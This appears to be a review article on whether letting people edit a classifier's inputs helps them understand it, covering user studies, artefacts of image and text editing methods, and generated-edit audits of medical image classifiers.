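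*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) identifies what-if analysis, in which the user changes a patient's details to see how the prediction changes, as a recurring feature of medical AI systems. One of its experts, E11, described adjusting the drugs and doses for a patient with high blood pressure "to see how these changes affect the patient's blood pressure". This is a question about the patient, and a classifier can answer it only if its developers designed and tested it to predict the effects of treatment. The paper also warns designers to account for linked features, such as blood pressure and heart rate.

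*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) examined screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians using a diagnostic system. The senior clinicians explored the data to test the model's logic, while the junior ones interacted with the system much less and relied on its prepared summary. The recorded behaviour included paging through lists, so the finding is more about close inspection in general than about editing. It is consistent with the heartbeat study, where the physicians tested hypotheses and the students had none to test. Each study included only three junior participants, but both suggest that the least experienced users may not test a model even when they have a way to do so.

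## Controlled experiments on whether editing helps people

The heartbeat study could not isolate what the editor contributed, because every participant used it last and chose when to edit. A randomised experiment can do this by letting some people change inputs, or see changed inputs, and comparing them with people who can't. Researchers have run several such experiments, but they measured different outcomes:

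1. People feel that they understand the model.
2. They can predict its output for a new input.
3. They can find a real flaw in it.
4. They make better decisions with its help.

People's sense that they understand a classifier, their ability to predict its output, and the accuracy of their decisions when using it can each improve without the others. A physician might feel that she understands a heartbeat classifier and still be wrong about how it will label the next beat. She might also predict its output perfectly and still make a wrong diagnosis by relying on it.

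### Predicting the model's output

The best result for editing comes from an experiment on university admissions. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues asked 199 online workers to learn how a model sorted graduate-school applicants into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The model was linear, meaning that it multiplied each of an applicant's fifteen attributes, such as grades and test scores, by a weight and added up the results.

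The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four interfaces or, in the control group, only a list of the attributes. With the two interactive interfaces, participants could change any attribute and see the new decision. The two static ones showed a fixed set of applicants. One interface of each type also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

Participants then answered 12 questions, such as how the model would classify an applicant or which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three questions hid the name of an attribute, so that participants couldn't rely on a general belief that, say, higher grades are good. The following averages come from adding up the paper's regression results:

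| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static with bar chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive with bar chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

On average, the interactive groups answered about 1.6 more questions correctly than the static groups. If the five groups were about the same size, this is roughly 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. The paper itself reports a gain of 2.06 questions, apparently because its regression counted the control group as a static group.

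The interactive groups also spent over four minutes longer, so some of their gain may have come from extra study rather than from editing. Participants seem to have had the interface available during the quiz, so they could have entered an applicant from a question and read off the decision. The average score of about 7 out of 12 suggests that few people did this consistently, but the score may partly measure skill with the tool.

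Editing helped much less with a harder model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each of 173 online workers read 30 reviews. For each one, they guessed the classifier's answer, then reworded the review to lower the classifier's confidence, without changing the experience it described. The score updated as they typed, and they made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each worker saw scores for about 225 texts. Even so, the groups guessed correctly only 53.1% to 60.5% of the time, when chance was about 50%.

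The groups differed in what else they saw while practising, such as highlights on the words that mattered most. No kind of highlight clearly improved the guesses. One group also received lists of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class. On test reviews, without the lists or highlights, this group reversed 31.6% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 12.4% for a group that had received no help. However, only 55.7% of its guesses were correct. These participants had learned which words pushed the classifier towards each class, but not how all the words in a review combined to produce a prediction.

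Every participant could edit, so Arora and colleagues' experiment does not show how much editing helped. It does show that a lot of editing can leave people almost unable to predict a classifier. The difference from the admissions experiment probably has two causes. The admissions model used fifteen attributes, while a review classifier may respond to any word. People also have sensible expectations about grades, whereas Arora and colleagues deliberately chose a task for which people have little useful intuition. (People detect fake reviews with about 60% accuracy, and the classifiers with almost 90%.)

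### Finding a real flaw

To test whether people can find a classifier's flaws, researchers need to know what the flaws are. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) therefore planted some. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. Among animals with legs in between, the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, which encouraged the classifier to learn colour as a shortcut. They also made the blocks rounder on Stretchies whose legs were clearly moved outwards, but left the background colour and the animal's posture unrelated to the class.

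They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 240 online participants with academic degrees. After they removed people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, 192 remained. Each participant saw 50 images in one of three displays:

- The baseline showed unedited images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score.
- The counterfactual display showed ten animals, one per row, which the software altered step by step from one class towards the other.
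- The concept display highlighted parts of images that corresponded to patterns found automatically inside the network.

To make the counterfactual images, the researchers used an invertible network, which can turn an image x into a list of features z and turn the list back into exactly the same image. The score is a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = w · z + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The software replaces z with z + αw and converts the result back into an image. This changes the score by α(w · w), so choosing α sets the size of the change in advance.

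Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table shows how many answered correctly. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers changed one attribute at a time and reran the classifier.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Predictions reversed by changing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 41.7% |
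| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 7.1% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 3.9% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 2.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 3.5% (rotation), 3.6% (bending) |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | |

Overall, people did not answer significantly more accurately with the counterfactual display than with the baseline (P = 0.441). The difference was 3.7 percentage points, or less than a fifth of a question per person. Accuracy was far lower with the concept display, at about 32%, below the 50% expected from random answers.

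For someone looking for a shortcut, the result for colour matters more than the average. Of the participants who saw counterfactual images, 82% identified the colour bias, compared with 59% in the baseline group, though the registered plan did not include comparisons for single attributes. The counterfactual images also caused false alarms because they altered the background slightly, by about a tenth as much as they altered the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants noticed this, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant, which was a reasonable inference from images in which both had changed.

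They may have been partly right. Changing only the background reversed 2.6% of predictions, compared with 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues counted shape as relevant because its effect had a fairly consistent direction, and the background as irrelevant because its effect could go either way. But a classifier still violates an invariance expectation if its answer sometimes changes when only the background does.

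Many participants also expected a relevant attribute to fit every image. One baseline participant dismissed colour because both kinds of animal included blue ones. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, which was a tendency rather than a rule. Participants could have avoided this problem by changing a single animal's colour and watching the score, but the experiment didn't let them. They saw edits chosen by an algorithm, while the researchers used cleaner, one-attribute edits to work out the correct answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence about counterfactual images but only indirect evidence about an editor that people control.

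### Deciding better

Finding a flaw doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested people's decisions directly, with 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial in one task, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in another. In the third, they read a person's short online biography and guessed which of five professions the person had.

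Each participant studied a few practice examples and then judged 20 new cases, half of which were unlike the classifier's training data. The researchers had trained the classifiers only on older defendants and longer biographies, so defendants under 25 or 26 and short biographies were off-distribution. The table shows the accuracy of participants who worked without help, and of the classifier on the same cases:

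| Task | People, familiar cases | Classifier, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Classifier, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Other participants received help during practice, and some also had it while judging the new cases. The static version showed the classifier's prediction and coloured the important features. The interactive version also let people change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see whether the prediction changed. It displayed each feature's weight too, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of editing.

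Interactive help did not make people more accurate than static help in any task, for familiar or unfamiliar cases. Nor did it make them less likely to accept wrong predictions. The experiment was large enough for this to mean something. Each of the six groups in a task had 216 people, who judged ten cases of each kind. If every answer has a 60% chance of being right, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about

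1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / (216 × 10)) ≈ 0.029

or 3 percentage points. (This ignores differences in skill between participants.) The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one. Participants in the groups with interactive help took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

There may have been little to gain in the two defendant tasks, because the classifiers had only seven facts about each defendant and were not very accurate themselves. Editing can show how a classifier uses those facts, but it can't add the missing information about what a defendant will do. The profession task had more room for improvement, because the classifier was 20.6 percentage points more accurate than people on familiar cases. Seeing its predictions while deciding made people more accurate, but static help worked about as well as interactive help, so the benefit seems to have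 come from having the predictions rather than from being able to explore them.

When the predictions were about defendants, people were often less likely to accept a wrong one if the case was unfamiliar to the classifier. They may have had some sense of when the classifier was unreliable, but the interactive version didn't improve that sense.

The researchers asked participants in the defendant tasks which features had most influenced their decisions. In the release task, people with interactive help were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the best predictors. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations could reinforce people's biases. This is possible, but they describe the analysis as exploratory, and race did correlate with the outcome in the reoffending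 data. A simpler explanation is that letting people change a feature draws their attention to it.

Some people also didn't know what to do with the controls. In a pilot study with 15 participants, some barely touched them while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". The researchers added a video demonstration and a reminder before the main experiment. Physicians in the heartbeat study also had trouble choosing an edit, so the problem isn't limited to people who know little about the subject.

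### Feeling that one understands

In the admissions experiment, participants with an interactive interface rated their understanding about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale than those with a static one, a much smaller effect than interactivity had on their quiz scores. Other factors also affected ratings and scores differently. People with more technical knowledge rated their understanding higher but did not score better. Those with a degree answered about one more question correctly without rating their understanding higher, and the bar chart also improved scores while barely changing the ratings.

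Liu and colleagues found that in both defendant tasks, people considered the interactive help more useful than the static help while making their decisions, although it made them no more accurate. In the profession task, people considered the two about equally useful.

Much of the research with professionals also measures opinions, often of explanations generated by an algorithm. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared feature importance, counterfactuals and rules as explanations for a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. All three increased clinicians' trust in the model and their understanding of it. But in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), which had a very small sample, medical users found counterfactual explanations of why a patient had lost consciousness less plausible and harder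 to understand than explanations based on feature importance. The experts in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* preferred to see altered heart traces one at a time with the changes highlighted, because this took less effort.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, is more favourable. It found the most consistent benefits in 11 studies of example-based methods, a category that includes both counterfactual images and similar past cases. The strongest study had 118 participants, who preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of saliency map on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. Two smaller studies reported better accuracy, but neither benefit came from editing. One, with 10 participants, presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other, with 16, showed similar cases. The result for similar cases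 fits the heartbeat study, where the neighbours seemed to help more than the editor.

Other recent work adds little evidence on whether editing improves decisions. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 20 participants said that counterfactuals helped them understand a bird classifier in general terms, but sometimes found the interactive features confusing or inconvenient. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used a game with interactive counterfactuals to measure their effect on trust. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) introduces an editor for inputs such as the length of a loan, but says a user study is still needed. By contrast, *Imaginative Thought*, a review of psychological research, reports that there are several hundred algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations.

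### Laypeople, experts and artificial tasks

Critics can argue that interactive explanations make people more confident without improving their decisions. Liu and colleagues' results support much of this, since people valued the interactive help and spent longer on it but decided no better. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, another systematic review, warns that using explanations inappropriately can lead clinicians to trust a model too much or too little. But the evidence that editing itself causes excessive trust is weak. Interactive interfaces did not change trust in the admissions experiment, and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between interactive and static help in how often people accepted wrong predictions.

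Defenders can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong tasks. Online workers don't know what should happen when a QRS complex gets wider, so they can't recognise a suspicious result. Even among the medically trained participants in the heartbeat study, only physicians tested hypotheses. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) also calls for more realistic evaluations of AI that supports clinical decisions. Liu and colleagues accept that their workers were not representative of judges and that judges might have done better with the same tool, but add that judges also find the task hard.

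This reply is partly persuasive, but lack of knowledge can't explain all the disappointing results. Most people have a good idea of what a teacher or a surgeon does, yet interactive help didn't improve their guesses about professions. Sixt and colleagues invented their animals so that anyone could become an expert within minutes, yet counterfactual images didn't help more overall than a sorted grid of ordinary ones. The animals are artificial, but this also removed a difficulty that real experts face, since nobody knows for certain which features a medical classifier should use.

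The reply is strongest when the task is to find flaws. A physician who knows that a chest drain is not a sign of disease can spot a shortcut that a layperson would accept. None of the three main comparisons tested this, because Cheng and colleagues measured prediction, Liu and colleagues measured decisions, and Sixt and colleagues used a flaw that people could recognise without outside knowledge.

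Testing it with professionals would be expensive. Suppose that half of physicians find a planted flaw without an editor and 70% find it with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

physicians in each group, or 180 in total. The heartbeat study had 11. Sixt and colleagues could recruit hundreds of people because they paid online workers an average of £11.45 an hour, and their whole project cost about £5,000. Researchers could manage with fewer physicians by giving each one several classifiers with different planted flaws, some with the editor and some without.

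## Experiments on how the method of editing changes the answer

To test whether a classifier needs the ball in a photograph of a baseball player, a tester has to choose what to put in its place. A black patch, a blur and generated grass all remove the ball, but the classifier may respond differently to each. Researchers have measured this by making the same edit in several ways, and by making edits that don't change the content.

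### What each method leaves behind

| Method | What fills the region | What can remain or appear |
|---|---|---|
| Blacking out | One flat colour | A hard-edged shape that gives away the size of the missing object |
| Blurring | A smoothed copy of the region | Enough of the original to recognise it |
| Filling in | A continuation of the surroundings | Repeated patterns, or whatever usually appears in such a place |
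| Swapping | Material from another real image | Seams, mismatched lighting and traces of the old image |
| Generating with a diffusion model | New content that fits a written description | Changes elsewhere in the image |

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much the size of a removed object reveals about its class. They trained a network on objects against black backgrounds, then tested it on pictures with the objects removed. It still chose the correct class out of nine about 23% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, apparently by using the size of the gap. They did not fill the gaps with a neural network because that network might have learned, for example, that a hole in a flower usually contains an insect.

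Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2025) warn in *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* that GANs, an older type of image generator, can add round blobs that resemble tumours or clots. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produce such blobs much less often, but they can blend similar kinds of image into something false.

### Blanked regions

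*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared how two types of network respond when parts of a photograph are removed. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it needs a value for every pixel. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It can work with any number of tokens, so the software can leave some out.

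The researchers used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection with 1,000 classes, and divided each into 196 squares. They blacked out some of the squares when testing ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and dropped the tokens for those squares when testing ViT-S, a transformer.

When researchers blacked out half the squares in an image at random, ResNet-50 predicted classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle" far more often than before. These classes fit the pattern of black squares better than the photographs. Once a quarter of an image was missing, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important squares first. The transformer's predictions usually stayed the same or changed to a related class.

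Using the dataset's average colour or random colours instead of black made little difference. Blurring reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly recognise photographs that they had blurred all over, so the blur had not really removed the content.

The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out squares. It still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with dropped tokens, so the type of network accounts for much of the difference. The bias was weaker when the squares were very large, so someone who covers a single object with one patch may see less of it than Jain and colleagues did.

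The bias also affects explanation methods that remove parts of an image, such as LIME, which supplied the highlights for the baseline display in the heartbeat study. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the regions it rated most important with one colour matched those with another hardly more than random regions would.

In another experiment, they removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the predictions for other objects changed. The transformer's predictions changed less, but they are not necessarily the better evidence, because a classifier that uses people as a clue to nearby objects should change its answer when the people are removed.

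Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the squares missing reduced the bias considerably. However, the retrained network may rely on different features, so tests on it may not apply to the original.

### Missing words

Removing words from a text can cause a similar problem, because a language model may never have learned from sentences with many words missing. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words:

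- deleting them and closing the gap
- replacing them with a placeholder symbol
- leaving them in place but making the network ignore them
- replacing their embeddings with zeros
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gaps

One experiment used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained ten times each on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding how two sentences relate logically. Every editing method then removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the words.

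Using the placeholder and ignoring words preserved accuracy best. When BERT judged film reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the placeholder did. On the same task, deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than ignoring them did. Averaging over suggested words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

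Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the edited text is further from the training data. This is reasonable for zeros and placeholders, which carry no meaning, but less so for words suggested by a language model. If the model fills a gap in a favourable review with "dull", the text looks ordinary and a change in the classifier's answer would be justified.

They accept that the replacement caused the change in output but question what the change reflects. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a tester then replaces the only word in an input with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the model's sentiment training, so the output depends largely on the model's random starting weights and its designers' settings. A person who sees the result will probably assume it reflects something the model learned about sentiment.

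One remedy is to add to the training data a copy of each example with most of its words missing. This improved accuracy on the reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods it was tested with. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by an average of 0.7 points. If developers train the model they plan to deploy in this way from the start, testers can examine that model instead of a substitute.

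### Changing the background

In their main experiment, Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from a photograph of the same class, such as another fish, and others from a randomly chosen class. Both versions have the rough edges of a cut-out, so comparing accuracy between them measures reliance on backgrounds better than comparing either with the original photographs.

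The following table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images of the nine classes in the test.

| Training data | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

The second network seems to rely on the class of the background more than the first. Its accuracy was 14.3 points lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones, while the first network's was only 6.0 points lower. Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs hides this difference, because accuracy fell by similar amounts, 19.9 points for the first network and 20.7 for the second. Most of the first network's fall therefore came from something other than the class of the background. Cutting and pasting probably explains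 much of it, but a fish may also look odd in another fish's surroundings.

Newer models still rely on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports the same test for networks trained on images and captions by three methods. A simple classifier used their embeddings to choose among the nine classes. Accuracy was 17.2 to 18.7 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photographs, and the new method, LeVLJEPA, had the smallest drop. But subtracting the drop on same-class backgrounds leaves 11.3 points for LeVLJEPA and 11.1 for an existing method, SigLIP, so LeVLJEPA's apparent advantage over SigLIP disappears. In 2020, the corresponding figures for networks trained only on the nine classes ranged from 12.6 to 22.0 points.

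Some experiments that change the background have no such control. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used a generative editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 types of surroundings, producing 33,000 images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was on average 23.78 points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. Because the comparison is with the originals, these figures include the effect of anything else the editor changed.

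Replacing a background can also change a classifier's scores when the new background is of the same type. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) used 23,176 composite images of birds to compare changing the background's type with swapping in another background of the same type. For three of the models' set-ups, the same-type swap moved the score margin between classes about 60–72% as much as the change of type did. A tester who changed a single background and attributed the whole shift to its type would therefore considerably overestimate the effect of type.

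Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, checks more directly whether pasting itself affects a classifier's answers. Before testing a classifier on new backgrounds, Li pastes each object back onto its original background. If the number of correct answers on 800 images changes by more than eight, Li excludes the classifier. Of 20 classifiers held back for testing, 18 passed on the first set of photographs and 14 on the second. Li compares only the totals, so a classifier could pass by gaining as many correct answers as it lost.

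Li used 20 other classifiers to find the hardest way of matching eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background. On new photographs, the 14 classifiers that passed averaged 43.7% accuracy on these combinations, compared with 50.3% on random ones. Most of the difference came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. An average over many backgrounds can hide differences between them. For the 20 classifiers, putting aeroplanes on buildings instead of plain grey lowered accuracy by 51 points, while putting them on clouds lowered it by only 4.

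### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks recognised far fewer of these than people did. But the networks had learned from photographs, so they may have failed because the images looked unfamiliar rather than because the texture was missing.

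The researchers therefore kept both cues and made them disagree. Using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, they made 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They then counted how many answers matched each cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. Training ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, although people and networks both gave a substantial number of them.

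Later work casts doubt on the images themselves. Style transfer adds texture to the whole picture, including the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the added texture from the background and left it inside the object. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had, although it should hardly affect a measure of shape recognition. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines.

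*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of putting them in conflict. It found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods can reduce this reliance substantially. Part of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues may be about definitions. Some of the earlier "textures" were pictures of many bottles side by side, so a network that recognised the outline of a single bottle would have counted as preferring texture. The two experiments also measure different things, since a classifier can use two cues equally well when it has both but still favour one when they conflict.

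In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still favoured texture on images whose shape and texture conflict, while networks trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape. Because such images have faults, the difference between the two groups is more informative than either score. Burgert and colleagues also found that medical imaging models relied more on colour, so conclusions about photographs may not apply to scans.

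### Protecting part of an image with RadEdit

A diffusion editor trained on real scans learns which features tend to occur together. If it is used to remove a collapsed lung, it may therefore remove the chest drain too, which would invalidate a test of whether a classifier relies on drains.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, address this with two masks. The edit mask marks what should change, and the keep mask marks what must stay. They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays. To edit an image, the software adds noise and then removes it in many steps:

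1. The model estimates the noise twice, once with the written description (ε₁) and once without it (ε₀).
2. Inside the edit mask, the software uses ε₀ + w(ε₁ − ε₀), with w set to 15, so that the description has a strong effect.
3. Outside the edit mask, it uses only ε₀. The surroundings can adjust to the edit, but the description does not directly affect them.
4. Inside the keep mask, it restores the original content.

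These steps operate on a compressed version of the image, so small differences may still appear inside the keep mask when the software converts the image back to pixels. The software also discards edits that score below 0.2 on a directional check like PRISM's.

Pérez-García and colleagues made two sets of edited X-rays. In one, they removed signs of COVID-19 but kept markings that revealed where the X-ray came from. In the other, they removed the collapsed lung but kept the chest drain. They tested each set on a classifier whose training data encouraged it to rely on the markings or the drain, and on another whose training should have made it more robust.

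| Edit | Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removed | Biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 removed | More robust | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung removed | Biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung removed | More robust | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The more robust classifiers serve as a control. If the edits had produced bad images, these classifiers should have failed too. They did not, which is strong evidence that the biased classifiers relied on shortcuts, although this check would miss an editing fault that affected only the biased ones. All the edited images were supposed to be free of the disease, so the last column measures only false alarms, and a classifier that never diagnosed the disease would score 100%.

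The more robust classifier for collapsed lungs still lost 12 points on the edited images. Pérez-García and colleagues think it still relies on drains to some extent, but imperfect edits could also be responsible for the drop. The real test set was a weak check because it had only 16 images with a drain and no collapse, compared with more than 600 edited ones.

Another experiment compared editing methods on networks that outline the lungs. The researchers edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, intending to leave the lungs' borders unchanged, then compared the more robust network's outlines with the original ones. The Dice score measures the overlap, with 100 for a perfect match. It was 95.5 on the unedited images, 93.9 after RadEdit, and at most 80.1 after LANCE, an editor that uses no masks. A tester using LANCE could have blamed the network for a fall of at least 15 points that came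 mostly from the editor. Masks alone did not prevent such a fall, because a version of RadEdit that used masks but encoded the original image differently scored 86.2.

The tester has to suspect a shortcut before drawing a mask around it. DiffEdit, which generates masks automatically, produced poor ones that often included the drain. Masks also work only when the features occupy mostly different areas of the image, so they can't separate a tumour's texture from its shape.

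### What image editors change by accident

General-purpose editors have improved quickly, but recent tests show that they still make unrequested changes. In *PaintBench*, Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave 11 editors 1,920 tasks with exactly one correct result, such as moving a triangle or changing its colour. They scored the result pixel by pixel:

score = correctly edited pixels / (all pixels that should change + pixels wrongly changed elsewhere)

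Suppose an editor recolours all 1,000 pixels of a triangle correctly but also alters 4,000 pixels of the background. Its score is 1,000 / 5,000, or 20%. The best editor, Nano Banana 2, averaged 17.1%. The best score for removing a shape, one of the easier tasks, was 50.6%, while the best for resizing one was 7.8%. The tasks use simple shapes and the scoring is strict about colour and position, so an editor with a low score may still be useful for testing classifiers.

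*Beyond Plausibility* (2026) scored how well image editors preserved the area outside the region they were allowed to change in graphics, charts, web pages and slides. FLUX.1-Kontext scored 91.64 out of 100 and GPT-Image-2 84.52, while the much older InstructPix2Pix scored 39.19. But on PaintBench, FLUX.1-Kontext scored only 3.9% and GPT-Image-2 16.3%. An editor can preserve the surroundings well and still fail to make the requested change, so a tester needs to check both.

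The side effects of an edit are also difficult to measure. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) compared a pixel-similarity measure with GPT-4.1's ratings of how well edits avoided changes the instruction hadn't requested. One editing technique clearly reduced pixel similarity but changed the ratings by no more than 0.16 on a ten-point scale. The ratings may matter more to someone making a picture, but a high rating is weak reassurance for someone testing a classifier, because adversarial examples show that changes people can't see may reverse a prediction.

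Unrequested changes also build up over successive edits. *ACEdit* (2026) measured them after ten edits on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score means fewer such changes. The paper's own method scored 3.85, the model it builds on 3.03 and another method 1.29. A tester comparing ten edits should therefore make each one from the original image.

### Checking the edit before blaming the classifier

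The simplest check is to make an edit that should change nothing. Li does this by pasting an object back where it came from. With a diffusion editor, a tester can mask a region and prompt for the content already there. If the classifier's score changes, the editing process is responsible.

A suitable control for a removal is to remove an irrelevant region of the same size in the same way. For example, if the test edit blacks out a chest drain, the control edit could black out a patch of empty background.

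Repeating an edit with a second method is most useful when the two methods have different faults. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) shows objects alone on black, white and patterned-noise backgrounds, which reduces the risk that a result depends on one particular background. But all three are artificial, and Jain and colleagues found the same bias with several fill colours. Comparing a black patch with tissue from another patient's scan, as in MiMICRI, would be more informative.

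The following invented example combines the last two checks. The numbers are changes in a classifier's score for a collapsed lung.

| Method | Edit to the drain | Edit to an empty region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacking out | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Swapping in real tissue | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

The black patch alone makes the drain seem nearly three times as important as the swap does. After the tester subtracts the effect of editing an empty region, the two methods roughly agree. Subtraction assumes that the effects of the patch and of losing the drain add up, which may be false. If the methods had still disagreed after subtraction, the tester would need to inspect the edited images, and perhaps run them through a classifier known not to rely on drains, before drawing a conclusion about the original classifier.

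## Audits of medical image classifiers with generated edits

Masking a chest drain tests a cue that the tester already suspects, but generated edits can also uncover cues that nobody suspected. A generative model alters an image until the classifier, which stays fixed, changes its answer. Experts then compare the versions and name the differences. Such audits have found classifiers relying on ordinary medical signs, but also on cues such as eyeliner and the tint of a photograph.

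### Training a generator against a fixed classifier

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) developed software that takes an image and a desired change in the classifier's score, then generates a version of the image with roughly the new score. A series of these versions might show a chest X-ray changing gradually from healthy to diseased.

The method trains three networks together. An encoder E turns an image x into a list of numbers. A generator G turns the list back into an image, given a target score. A discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The weights of the classifier f stay fixed, but training requires its gradients, so the method needs more access to the model than editing by hand does.

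Let δ be the desired change in score and x_δ the generated version. The software divides the range of scores into equal bins and gives the generator the bin c that contains f(x) + δ. If c₀ is the bin of the original score, then x_δ = G(E(x), c), and training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

1. The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator can tell the generated image from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic images.
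2. The classifier loss, D_KL(f(x) + δ ‖ f(x_δ)), is high when the new score misses its target.
3. The reconstruction loss, ‖x − G(E(x), c₀)‖₁, adds up the pixel differences that appear when the user asks for no change.
4. The cycle loss, ‖x − G(E(x_δ), c₀)‖₁, adds up the differences that remain when the generator alters an image and then tries to change it back.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a target score p and an actual score q, it is

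D_KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

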